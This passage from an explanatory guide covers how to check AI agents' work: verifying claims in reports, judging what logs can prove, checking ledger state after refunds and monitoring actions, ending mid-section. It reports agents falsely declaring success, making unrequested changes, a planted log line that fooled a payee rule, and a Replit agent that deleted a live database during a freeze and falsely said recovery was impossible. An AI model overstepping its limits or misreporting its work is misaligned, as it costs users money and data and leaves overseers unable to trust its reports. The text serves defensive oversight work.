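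Breaking the report into specific claims probably helps because it narrows what the checker has to look for. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones, but only 36 at finding the faulty step and identifying the type of error.

A person can follow much the same procedure, or ask the agent to prepare it:

1. Split the report into statements that can each be true or false on their own.
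2. Attach to each one the command and its output, the line of code or the file that supports it.
3. Open that record at its source, and make sure it concerns the same version, the same part of the product and the same conditions as the claim.
4. Mark the claim as supported or contradicted, and mark everything else as unverified.
5. Compare the list with the original request, and add whatever the report leaves out.

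The checker has to open the source because an agent that invents a result can also invent a quotation. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim comes with a type of evidence and a locator for where that evidence should be. A program retrieves the content itself and checks exact claims, such as a stored amount, directly against it. It passes claims that need interpretation to a model that sees only the claim and the retrieved content. If the program cannot retrieve the source, it rejects the claim, as it does in one example where an agent claims to have emailed a report.

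A missing record should count neither for a claim nor as proof that it is false. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) applies this rule to evaluations of agents by withholding a verdict when evidence is missing. It also requires a list, fixed in advance, of what the evidence should cover, because without one nobody can tell what is missing. The comparison with the request in step 5 is meant to reveal such gaps, since an agent that silently skips 85 files may make no false claims about them.

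Sometimes a checker can produce the missing evidence. The system in *Beyond the Text* (2026) checks papers written by agents by running their code and linking the outputs to the papers' claims, until it has enough evidence or has used up its budget. This can take as much computation as the original work if the agent ran long experiments.

Suppose the agent's full report on the shipping fix is: "The checkout used the wrong comparison. I fixed the free-shipping threshold and added a test for an order of exactly $50. All tests pass, and the checkout now follows the shop's policy." The checker could fill in the following table:

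| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout used the wrong comparison | The old code gives free shipping only above $50 | Supported |
| The agent added a test for exactly $50 | The test is in the pull request, fails on the old code and passes on the new code | Supported |
| All tests pass | The trace contains a full test run, but the agent edited the checkout code afterwards | Unverified until somebody reruns the tests |
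| The agent fixed the threshold | A search for shipping calculations finds the old comparison in the invoicing code | Contradicted for invoices |
| The checkout follows the shop's policy | No document settles whether the $50 counts before or after discounts | Unverified until somebody at the shop decides |

The two supported claims are the easiest to confirm, and a hurried reviewer might stop after checking them. But they don't support the other three claims, which matter more to customers.

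Yang and colleagues recommend that a corrected report keep what the agent has established and separate it from what remains open. Here it could read: "The checkout now gives free shipping at exactly $50, and a new test covers this. I have not rerun all tests since my last edit. The invoicing code still has the old comparison, and I don't know whether the $50 threshold applies before or after discounts."

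They also warn against judging agents only by the number of false claims in their reports. An agent could get a perfect score by reporting that it had changed some code and verified nothing, and the reviewer would have to rediscover the work already done. A fair score would also give credit for each correct claim that the agent backs with evidence.

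## Recording a run and judging what the log can prove

Checking a report against the trace works only if the trace is accurate. In the refund case, a program wrote each entry at some point between the model and the payment system, so it could record only what passed through that point.

### Where a run leaves records

The table lists five places where the shop could record the refund.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
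|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes | The plan, the model's stated reasons, what it considers finished | Whatever the model leaves out or gets wrong | The agent, and anyone who can edit its files |
| The software that runs the agent | Messages, tool calls, and responses as they arrived | What a tool did after receiving the call | The team that runs the agent, and sometimes the agent |
| A tool gateway, a separate service that passes calls on to the tools | The exact request and response | Calls that take another route, and the agent's reasons | The gateway's operators |
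| The operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections made | Which agent or task was responsible, and anything on other computers | The machine's administrators |
| The receiving service | Requests that reached it, and what it did with them | Requests that never arrived, and whether the shop's policy allowed them | The service's operators |

The agent's notes help people work out what it was trying to do, but they are weak evidence of what it did or why. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, points out that a model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

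Recording in the agent's software usually means adding code around the existing program. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) wraps each public function of the agent's program in a second function. This wrapper writes a "start" event with a summary of the arguments, runs the original function, and then writes either a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result or an "error" event. Other records hold the model's prompts, answers and visible reasoning, and the program's exchanges with databases and websites. The records share identifiers, so a reader can trace a database query back to the step that caused it. A logging failure never stops the agent, which is sensible in a debugging tool, but with refunds, money could move without leaving an entry. Even when there is an entry, its summary of the arguments may leave out the amount.

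An auditor may also want to hide the logging from the agent. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a research tool whose logging component is not exposed to the agent. This component records everything the model receives before each call, every tool definition and tool call, and every change to the files in the agent's workspace, so an auditor can check what information the agent had when it acted. However, whoever controls the software that runs the agent also controls this log.

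Companies that combine records from several products need common names for the same events. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides names for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. A span is the record of one such operation from start to end. OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions "Development", and they keep changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the old name will miss records that use only the new one. TrueFoundry recommends adopting the conventions and tracking their version, which a company can do by storing the version number with each record.

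Operating system records can show effects that the agent's software didn't log, such as a test script changing a file, but linking those effects to the agent is difficult. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) match each command in a tool call with processes that started no more than three seconds later. Their program links the command to a process only if exactly one fits. The link can still be wrong if the program missed the real process and a similar one started at about the same time.

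The version that works on all common operating systems only takes snapshots, so it often misses short processes. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, it caught 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. With a snapshot every 500 milliseconds, it caught none of these and 13 of 30 that lasted about 263 milliseconds. A more thorough Linux version follows the agent's processes continuously, but neither version can record what happens inside a remote payments service.

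The payments service has the best evidence of whether the money moved, and the agent cannot edit the service's records. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service sign a receipt for each call it receives, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and post it to a public log. The owner could then reconstruct what the agent did without trusting the agent or the company that runs it. This works only with services that adopt the protocol, so the shop has to query any others directly.

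For a log from any of these places to serve as ground truth, it has to pass four tests:

- Completeness: did every relevant effect pass a point where something recorded it?
- Accuracy: does the entry show an effect, or only an attempt?
- Integrity: could the party under scrutiny have changed the record?
- Sufficiency: does the record settle the question?

### Completeness

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the invented example of a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. To make this checkable, Zhao and colleagues narrow the claim to external emails the agent sent with attachments in March, and require a prior approval that names the recipient and the attachment. Three logs bear on the claim: the agent's own, the approval server's, and the mail gateway's, which every external email has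 to pass through.

In one variant, the agent's log lists three such emails and the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao and colleagues leave the case undecided until another record shows who sent the email. The firm could have avoided part of this uncertainty by giving the agent an account that nobody else uses.

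One unapproved email contradicts the claim, provided that the log of approvals is complete. But Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's log alone can never confirm the claim. Adding an unlogged, unapproved email to any history in which the claim is true makes the claim false but leaves the log unchanged. A rule that confirmed the claim from the original log would also confirm it for the new history, where it is false.

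In another variant of the example, the firm lost an hour of the approvals log while moving it to new storage. Nobody can tell whether a person approved an email sent in that hour, so Zhao and colleagues report the loss as a record-keeping failure and give no verdict on the email.

Numbering the log's entries helps detect missing ones. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes software that numbers events as they arrive and marks a monitor as out of step when there is a gap in the events it received. But numbering cannot reveal an event that never reached the software. To find such events, the shop has to compare its log with a record that somebody else keeps, such as the payments ledger, and check each against the other. A refund that appears only in the ledger suggests a gap in the agent's log, while one that appears only in the log suggests that the refund failed or that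 the agent invented it.

Some gaps are deliberate, because keeping a sample of traces costs less than keeping them all. If the shop keeps one trace in ten, chosen at random, it can still estimate how often its runs fail. But when a customer disputes a particular refund, there is a 90 percent chance that the trace is gone. If two runs paid the same refund, the chance of having both traces is 1 percent. A better compromise is to keep a record of every call that changes something and sample the rest.

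### Accuracy

A genuine log entry may show only that the agent attempted an action. Ferrando keeps a rejected request in the audit history but leaves it out of the sequence of completed effects. The shop needs both records, because counting every refund request as a refund would overstate what it had paid, and deleting the blocked requests would hide the agent's attempts. The log should therefore have separate entries for the request, the response and the confirmed effect, linked by a shared identifier.

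The operating system's records have a similar limit. Wong and Chen note that a record of a program opening a file doesn't show what the program read from it or wrote to it.

A log entry can also accurately record text that an attacker planted. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that trusted a payee if the trace already listed them as a known contact. One planted line in the right format usually defeated the rule until the researchers required the payee to come from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made.

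A log can show events in the wrong order even when every entry is otherwise correct. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the approvals server records an approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway records the delivery at 10:02:15. If the gateway's clock had been five seconds slow, it would have recorded the delivery at 10:02:10, and the email would seem to have been sent before anyone approved it.

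Ferrando avoids comparing clocks by using the order in which events reach one central program. This works only where such a program exists, and an event delayed on the way may still be recorded out of order. A reference from one record to another is more reliable. If the record of the email contains the approval's number, and the server issues that number only after a person approves, the approval must have come first. The shop could likewise have its identity check issue a number that every refund request must include.

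### Integrity

Users can add entries to an append-only log but can't change or delete old ones. By itself, this is only a rule in the logging software. AlSayyad and colleagues write append-only logs to text files, and anyone with permission to edit those files could presumably change them with another program.

A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the data produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the previous one:

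h_i = H(e_i, h_(i−1))

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its fingerprint, and H is the hash function. If entry 2 records a timeout from the payments service and somebody later changes it to "success", its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one that went into entry 3. *aiAuthZ* (2026) explains that an edit to any record breaks every later link, and that a checking program reports the first break.

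But somebody who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute all the later fingerprints, which takes a computer very little time. A second party therefore has to hold a copy of a recent fingerprint. If the shop's accountant has the fingerprint of entry 100, the accountant can detect any change to the first 100 entries. Somebody could still rewrite later entries undetected until the accountant gets a newer fingerprint.

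A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed exactly this entry. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires both signatures and a chain, because signatures expose changes within a record, while a chain exposes the removal or reordering of whole records. Signatures help only if the right party holds the key, since an agent's software could use it to sign false entries.

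None of these techniques ensures that an entry is true. If the agent's software writes "success" after a timeout, the chain will protect that entry from later changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent records, protects the events that reach the recorder but explicitly does not aim to guarantee that all events do. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says that if the company under scrutiny runs the append-only log, people still have to trust that company.

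Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dai and colleagues (2026) introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, presumably because the entries were already false or missing when the chain was computed. A log kept outside the software flagged all 28. A company with a limited budget should therefore probably set up an independent record before adding cryptography to the agent's own log.

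Most agent-tracing systems have neither kind of protection, as far as their published descriptions show. Wang and colleagues survey 71 works and call protection against later changes the "least developed attribute" of agent tracing. The descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compare mention no tamper evidence or signing. The survey is not exhaustive, and a system may have features that its description leaves out. An unprotected log is good enough for a team debugging its own agent, but it becomes a problem when a customer, an auditor or a court has to rely on a log that the other side could have edited.

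### Sufficiency

A complete, accurate and protected log may still lack the one detail that a question depends on. Ferrando gives an exact condition for when a record contains enough. Let H be the set of histories that could have happened. For a history τ (the Greek letter tau), let obs(τ) be the log it leaves and b(τ) the correct answer to the question. The log is sufficient for the question if, for any two histories τ and τ′ in H,

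obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

In words, two histories that leave the same log must have the same answer. Ferrando proves that a method for getting the right answer from the log alone exists if and only if this condition holds:

1. If such a method exists, it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same log, so two histories with the same log must have the same correct answer.
2. If the condition holds, the method can answer each log with the correct answer for any history that leaves it. It doesn't matter which history it picks, since they all have the same answer.

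Suppose the shop leaves customer numbers out of its log to protect privacy, and the log contains the two lines "identity check passed" and "refund of $120 completed". In one possible history, the agent checked the identity of the woman with the boots and then refunded her. In another, it checked a different customer, whom it was talking to at the same time, and refunded the woman without checking her. Both histories leave the same two lines, so no auditor or AI model can tell from this log whether the agent checked the woman's identity before paying her.

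The payments ledger wouldn't help, because it is also the same in both histories. Adding a customer number to both lines would help, and so would adding a random code that stands for the customer. The ledger does help with the refund request that timed out, because it contains a refund in only one of the histories.

A log can be enough to answer one question but not another. If the two lines are accurate, they show that the agent paid $120. Whether a log is enough also depends on which histories are possible. If the shop handled only one customer at a time and started a new log for each, the history with the wrong customer could not occur, and the log would be enough to answer the question about identity too. A company that later lets its agent handle several customers at once may therefore no longer be able to answer some questions from its log, even though the log's format has not changed.

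Dropping log entries that seem irrelevant can also cause errors. Ferrando gives the example of a monitor that measures a time limit in events. If an approval must be among the last six events and somebody filters out routine diagnostic messages, an old approval will appear more recent than it was.

The condition concerns exact answers. If nearly all timeouts at the shop happen because the response to a successful refund was lost, the log still supports a good guess that a refund went through. That may be enough for a monthly estimate, but not for telling a particular customer that her refund went through.

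Applied to the refund, the four tests lead to a different record for each question:

| Question | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the agent request the refund more than once? | The gateway's log, if no request can bypass the gateway |
| Did the customer get exactly one refund? | The payments service's complete record for the order |
| Did the agent check her identity first? | Records of the check and the refund, both with her number and in a reliable order |
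| Did the agent change any other order? | The database's own list of changes, complete for that period, if the agent has its own account |
| Was she entitled to the refund? | None of these logs alone, since somebody has to apply the shop's return policy |

### What to write down

Kekatos and colleagues propose a minimum of twelve fields for each event, for use by monitors that check an agent's actions against earlier ones. For the boots, the fields could look like this:

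| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 14:05:09, universal time, with the date |
| Actor | The refund agent |
| Tool | The payments service |
| Action | Refund |
| Object | The order for the boots |
| Recipient | The customer's card |
| Source | The order lookup that returned the card |
| Approval ID | The number of the approval, if the refund needed one |
| Session ID | The number of the conversation |
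| State before | Paid, nothing refunded |
| State after | $120 refunded |
| Trust domain | The shop's own database, as opposed to text in an email |

They derived the list from what was missing in three public collections of recorded agent runs. None had real timestamps, and none had explicit approvals in more than 1.2 percent of its runs. Adding a field for approvals would not have been enough, because in AgentDojo, one of the collections, the user writes a single message and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, another collection, agents have to ask before they change something, and users gave permission beforehand in 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs.

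Kekatos and colleagues argue that recording the fields adds little overhead because the agent's software has all of them when it calls a tool. But the software can't yet have the state after the action. If it later copies that state from the tool's response, the field records only what the response contained. The field would be evidence of the action's effect if it came from a separate reading of the ledger.

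The shop would also need to add some fields. The list has no separate field for the amount, although Kekatos and colleagues want approvals to be tied to an exact payee and amount. It also lacks a field for the program that wrote the entry and one for a request number, which would distinguish one refund sent twice from two different refunds. Zhao and colleagues find a similar gap in a draft internet standard for agent identity, whose seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

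### Privacy and storage

A full trace may contain customers' messages, source code, passwords and medical or financial details, so it needs protection. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less, restricting access, encrypting the content and limiting how long a company keeps it. They acknowledge that this conflicts with tamper protection, because a checker may need the deleted material.

Part of the conflict has a technical solution. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that can erase the encrypted content of old entries but keep the entries themselves, so the chain remains intact. A chain can still be verified if it covers a fingerprint of the content instead of the content itself. The fingerprint must be of the encrypted version or include random data. Otherwise, anyone could test a list of likely email addresses to find a match. After erasure, a checker can still confirm that an entry existed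 and where it came in the sequence, but can no longer answer questions that depend on its content. The shop should therefore keep the content at least until customers can no longer dispute a refund.

Independent records raise the same concern, since they store customers' data in a second place. Zhao and colleagues suggest recording only the fields needed to settle the claims in question. For the refund, those could be the order number, amount, recipient and time, without any of the conversation.

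Detailed recording can also slow an agent down and produce large records. Wong and Chen ran three test jobs with and without their snapshot collector. The median increase in running time was 62 percent for the longest job and 409 percent for the shortest, which took less than a tenth of a second without recording. The longest took about 4.1 seconds without recording and 6.7 seconds with it, and left 12.4 megabytes of records. At that rate, an hour of activity would produce about 7 gigabytes. This overhead is probably near the upper end, because the test jobs constantly wrote files and started processes, whereas a real agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. A company has much more reason to accept the overhead for a coding agent that can run any command than for a refund agent that only calls two services.

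### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains a duty to keep logs, but it doesn't apply yet. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this and most other requirements for such systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and sets these dates:

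- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

A system that is already in use on the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exception may be hard to apply to agents, because companies often replace the underlying model and will have to work out whether that counts as a significant design change.

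The amendment also gives new powers to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems directly. The office can order the companies it supervises to keep any data and documents it needs to assess whether they comply. Companies that give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information face fines.

Technical standards for logging are nearly complete. Zhao and colleagues report that in September 2026 an international standard for AI system logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

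Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it does. An agent that issues refunds for boots probably doesn't, but one that decides which customers may buy on credit might. Zhao and colleagues point out that even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore have the automatic logs the article requires and still be unable to show that a customer received her refund.

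## Checking workflow actions against the state they leave behind

Checking whether the customer got her $120 requires comparing the payments ledger with what it should contain. A program can do most of this for routine actions such as refunds, bookings and account changes. It needs a postcondition, written before the run, that specifies the expected result. After the run, the program reads the system of record, allows for actions that take time to settle, looks for changes nobody requested, and compares the result with the other party's record.

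### Write the postcondition before the run

The postcondition for the boots should require exactly one new refund of $120 and an order status of "refunded". The customer may have returned a coat from the same order last month, and a rule that allows only one refund per order would then reject a correct payment. To identify new refunds, the program should save the order's state before the agent starts. The postcondition should also require that the money goes to the card used to buy the boots and that the agent changes nothing else.

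Someone who writes the postcondition after seeing the result may fit it to the result. If the ledger shows a refund of $108, they may assume that a $12 restocking fee explains the difference, whether or not the shop charges one. The expected amount should come from the order and the warehouse's record of the return, because a figure from the agent would repeat any mistake the agent made. When the agent should refuse a refund, the postcondition is that the ledger gains no refund.

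### Read the result by a route the agent does not control

The checking program needs its own access to the ledger and the orders database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it.

Auditors follow a similar principle. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees auditors, treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than purely internal evidence. Under a newer rule described in PCAOB (2025), auditors must evaluate whether outside records are reliable when they receive them electronically from the company itself. A bank record that an agent copies into its report needs the same evaluation.

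In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents rely on what a website shows them. They built copies of seven websites, including a shop, an email service and a travel site, and had agents attempt each of 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once on a version altered to include a problem such as a server error, a decoy record or a false success message. The instructions and the required result stayed the same, and a competent user could notice each alteration and work around it. A program scored each run by comparing the site's stored data before and after.

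| Agent's model | Passed on the normal site | Passed on the altered site | Failed, among altered runs where the agent declared completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |

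These six agents read a text version of each page. Four of them declared completion at the end of 99 to 100 percent of their altered runs, so the declaration carried almost no information. The other two, both Claude models, declared completion in only about 65 percent of runs, but their declarations were no more accurate. Three other agents, which worked from screenshots alone, declared completion even less often, and 65 to 94 percent of the runs they declared complete had failed.

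The last column doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the alterations to cause trouble, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. People's first-attempt pass rate also fell, but by less than the agents', from 76.4 to 66.4 percent on a subset of 140 tasks.

False success responses were the most damaging. In 504 of the altered runs, the site reported success without changing anything on the server, and 70 percent of these runs failed. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to return an item to the shop. It submitted the return, received a forged success response, and declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status, which would have shown that no return existed. It completed the same task on the normal site.

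An analysis in the AI Incident Database attributes a real incident with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to a similar omission. The agent never checked that its command to create a folder had worked.

### Allow for delayed settlement

A payments service can accept a refund that the customer never receives. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a guide from a large payments company, describes how this happens. The customer's bank may be unable to process the refund, for example because of a closed account, and return the money. Stripe then puts it back into the shop's balance and changes the refund's status to "failed". This can take up to 30 days. If the shop used Stripe, the program could read the following:

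| Time of the reading | The $120 refund in the ledger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A minute after the run | Pending | Not settled |
| The next day | Succeeded | Passes for now |
| Three weeks later | Failed, with the money back in the shop's balance | Fails, because the shop still owes the customer $120 |

A check that looks only for a $120 refund would pass all three times. By the third reading, the agent's run is long over and the orders database still lists the order as refunded, so nobody will act unless the program repeats the check. Stripe notifies the shop when a refund fails, and a scheduled query after 30 days would also catch cases where the shop's software missed the notification.

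A pending refund doesn't always resolve itself. Stripe's *Adds a field explaining why refunds are pending* (2025) lists three possible reasons: the refund is still processing, the original payment hasn't settled, or the shop's balance is too low. In the last case the shop has to add money, and if it waits too long, the refund fails.

The agent's message to the customer also needs checking against these times. The money may take about 5 to 10 business days to reach her, so the agent's promise of five days was optimistic.

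### Check that nothing else changed

Yin and colleagues call it overreach when an agent makes every required change but also modifies something it should have left alone. Overreach made up 18 percent of the failures they classified for the six text-based agents, and 26 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A check for only the required changes would have passed all these runs.

The list of things to protect can be longer than the list of required changes. One of the simplest tasks is to put the cheapest electronics item into the cart. Its specification requires that one change but protects the rest of the cart, the product list, addresses, payment methods, orders and returns.

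Unexpected changes are easier to detect in a benchmark, where nobody else is using the site. In a real shop, dozens of orders may change while the agent handles one refund. If the agent has its own database account, the checking program can flag any change by that account that the postcondition doesn't mention. Indirect effects are still difficult to catch. A new order status might cause other software to cancel the customer's loyalty points, and that change would appear under the other software's account.

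### Reconcile with the other party's record

The shop and the payments service each keep a record of refunds, and a duplicate may be obvious only when someone compares the two. An agent can create a duplicate by resending a request that timed out. To prevent this, many services let the sender attach an idempotency key, a unique label for the request. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe saves its response to the first request with a given key and returns it for any later request with that key, so a retry doesn't issue a second refund.

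This protection does not prevent every duplicate refund. Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. An agent that resumes the task two days later could therefore pay twice, as could an agent that generates a new key for each attempt. If the saved response is a server error, every retry with that key returns the same error. A program should check the ledger for the refund before anyone tries a new key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers that their software needs a way to reconcile failed requests with the server.

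Stripe also limits the total refund to the amount of the original payment, which stops only some duplicates. If the customer paid $120 for the boots alone, the service would reject a second $120 refund. If she paid $270 for the boots and a coat together, the service would accept both refunds because they total only $240. Saltzer and colleagues give duplicate suppression as an example of a function that may be of little value at a low level of a system. The payments service can recognise a repeated key, but only the shop can tell that two requests are for the same pair of boots.

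Totals can hide duplicates as well. Suppose the agent has to refund five customers $120 each, and the ledger shows five new refunds totaling $600. One customer may still have received two refunds and another none. Yin and colleagues avoid this error by matching each required change to a different actual change, so a duplicate cannot count as the missing refund.

The customer's bank has a record too. Within about 7 business days, Stripe can often supply a reference number that helps the bank trace a refund. If the shop refunds a purchase soon after the payment, the original charge may disappear from the customer's statement, so she wouldn't find a $120 credit even though she has her money back. With some bank debits, her bank can return the money after a complaint while the shop is also refunding it. She is then paid twice, although the shop issued only one refund, so the shop has to compare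 its refunds with its disputed payments.

### Checking again at the moment of writing

A check after the run can detect a double refund only once the money has left. An agent might read an order at 2:00, before anyone has refunded it. An employee then refunds it over the phone at 2:01, and the agent sends its own refund at 2:02. Idempotency keys don't prevent the second refund, because the two requests have different keys.

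Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied such cases with 16 operations, including deleting a file and granting somebody access. In their main test, they sent prepared requests to a database and changed the data just before the write. Some changes, such as revoking an approval, made the action unsafe, while others, such as adding an entry to an audit record, were harmless.

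| Check as part of the write | Unsafe writes, among all 3,520 trials | Blocked writes, among 1,600 trials with a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% |
| Has this record's version number changed? | 0% | 80% |
| Do the conditions for the action still hold? | 0% | 0% |

A database can raise a record's version number at every change, whether or not the change matters. If the customer corrects her phone number while the agent is working, a version check blocks the refund. A check of the conditions (the shop has accepted the return and nobody has refunded it) lets the refund through, but still blocks it if the colleague has already paid it. In a test with many simultaneous users, the safe work blocked by a version check rose from 4.8 to 45.5 percent of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10 to 70 percent.

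The condition check catches only the hazards its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues tried five further hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and the condition check missed all five. The version check stopped three but missed the two where the change was in another table. An organization that isn't sure it has listed every condition may therefore prefer the version check for rare, high-value actions, even though it will block some of them unnecessarily.

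Timing and the source of the version number also matter. When the researchers forced a change into the gap between a separate check and the write, the check worked no better than no check. When changes came at random times, it let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2 percent of attempts. In another test, they used the version number the model had written in its request instead of the one the software had recorded. This let through unsafe writes in 4.9 percent of cases, because models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

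The condition check takes a median of 0.19 milliseconds. The effort goes into writing the conditions and, for refunds, coordinating two systems, since the shop can't put its own conditions into the payments service's ledger. The shop could instead require everyone, including the colleague on the phone, to change the order from "paid" to "refund in progress" before paying the refund. If the database allows this change only once, whoever tries second has to stop.

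### A correct result from a faulty process

An agent that skips the identity check can still leave a correct ledger, but next time it could pay a stranger.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such cases in τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated airline and shop customers. It used GPT-5 to judge each run that the benchmark counted as a success on six points: whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether its statements about the policy, the data and its own actions were each true, whether it respected the customer's wishes, and whether it answered the customer's questions. Depending on the model and the type of customer, 27 to 78 percent of the successes had at least one violation.

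Counting the violations can change which model looks better. Mistral-Large-3 completed 68 percent of the shop tasks and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61 percent, but they completed only 16 and 27 percent, respectively, without violations.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had marked as faulty and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent for each model. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but it may still have missed violations. A wrong statement about baggage rules disqualifies a run, as does a forbidden cancellation, and only 24 to 35 percent of the violations in the airline cases were actions that broke the policy. The 27 to 78 percent is therefore not the share of customers who got something they weren't entitled to.

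*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) shows how varied these violations can be. In one example, a customer asks an airline agent to find clashes among her seven reservations, and the agent correctly cancels two. The benchmark gives it full marks. The paper's tool, AgentPex, flags the agent for not rereading the reservations to confirm the cancellations, and for giving an opinion by telling her that her itinerary "now makes more sense". The rereading step came from a plan that a language model had predicted. Skipping it could matter a great deal if a cancellation had failed silently, while the opinion hardly matters.

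Checking the process also takes more work than checking the result. For this one conversation, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its steps, and someone still has to separate the serious violations from the trivial ones. A shop could start with the few rules that could cost it money if broken, such as requiring an identity check before every refund, and have a program check every trace against them.

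### What the checks cost

A program can read back every refund, using one query for each. Deciding whether the customer deserved the refund means reading her messages, the return policy and the warehouse's notes on the boots, which is most of the work of handling the case. If someone paid $60 an hour takes six minutes to do this review, it costs $6. Assuming that catching an error prevents the whole loss, reviewing $120 refunds is worth the money only if it stops more than one in 20. For $1,200 refunds, the threshold is one in 200.

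On short tasks, even a quick manual check uses up much of the time an agent saves. On the normal sites in Yin and colleagues' study, people needed a median of about 76 seconds per task on their first attempt. Spending 40 seconds checking an agent's result would take more than half the time needed to do such a task by hand.

A query can confirm the basic result of every action in the table below. The actions differ in how long it takes to decide whether they were right, and in whether the shop can undo them. The entries are rough judgements for an ordinary shop.

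| Action | Deciding whether it was right | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a parcel as returned | Seconds, with the warehouse's record | Easy |
| Correct a delivery address | Seconds, with the customer's message | Easy until the parcel leaves |
| Give a colleague access to customer files | Minutes, if the manager has to confirm the need | Easy, except for what the colleague has already read |
| Refund a return | About as long as handling the case | Rarely possible after the first moments |
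| Answer a complaint by email | About as long as handling the case | Impossible |
| Delete old customer records | Possibly days, if several teams use them | Possible only with a working backup |

For the first two actions, an automatic check afterwards is usually enough, because the shop can correct what it finds. For the last three, any worthwhile judgement has to come before the action, and software has to hold the action back until that judgement is made. Stripe does let shops cancel some card refunds, but only for a short time and only by hand.

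An agent's claim that an action can't be undone also needs checking. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose software builds applications from instructions in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It admitted this when Lemkin questioned it, but told him that restoring the earlier version would not work. According to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*, it claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". Lemkin tried the restoration anyway and recovered the data.

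The public account is based mainly on Lemkin's posts. The Stack noted that he hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubted that a recently built test project counted as "production". The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is not evidence of why it deleted the data. Its false claim about recovery was part of an admission of failure, the kind of report people have least reason to doubt. Had Lemkin believed it, he might have given up data he still had. He could test the claim without relying on the agent by looking for earlier versions and trying to restore one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones automatically and improve its restoration system.

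## Setting up monitors that check actions as they happen

A runtime monitor can prevent a second refund for the boots only if it receives the agent's request before the payments service does. Setting up such a monitor means deciding which events it receives, which rule it checks, how to convert each tool call into an event, and what happens when a call breaks the rule.

### From a written policy to a rule

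A common policy is "no destructive action without prior approval". Kekatos and colleagues write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events:

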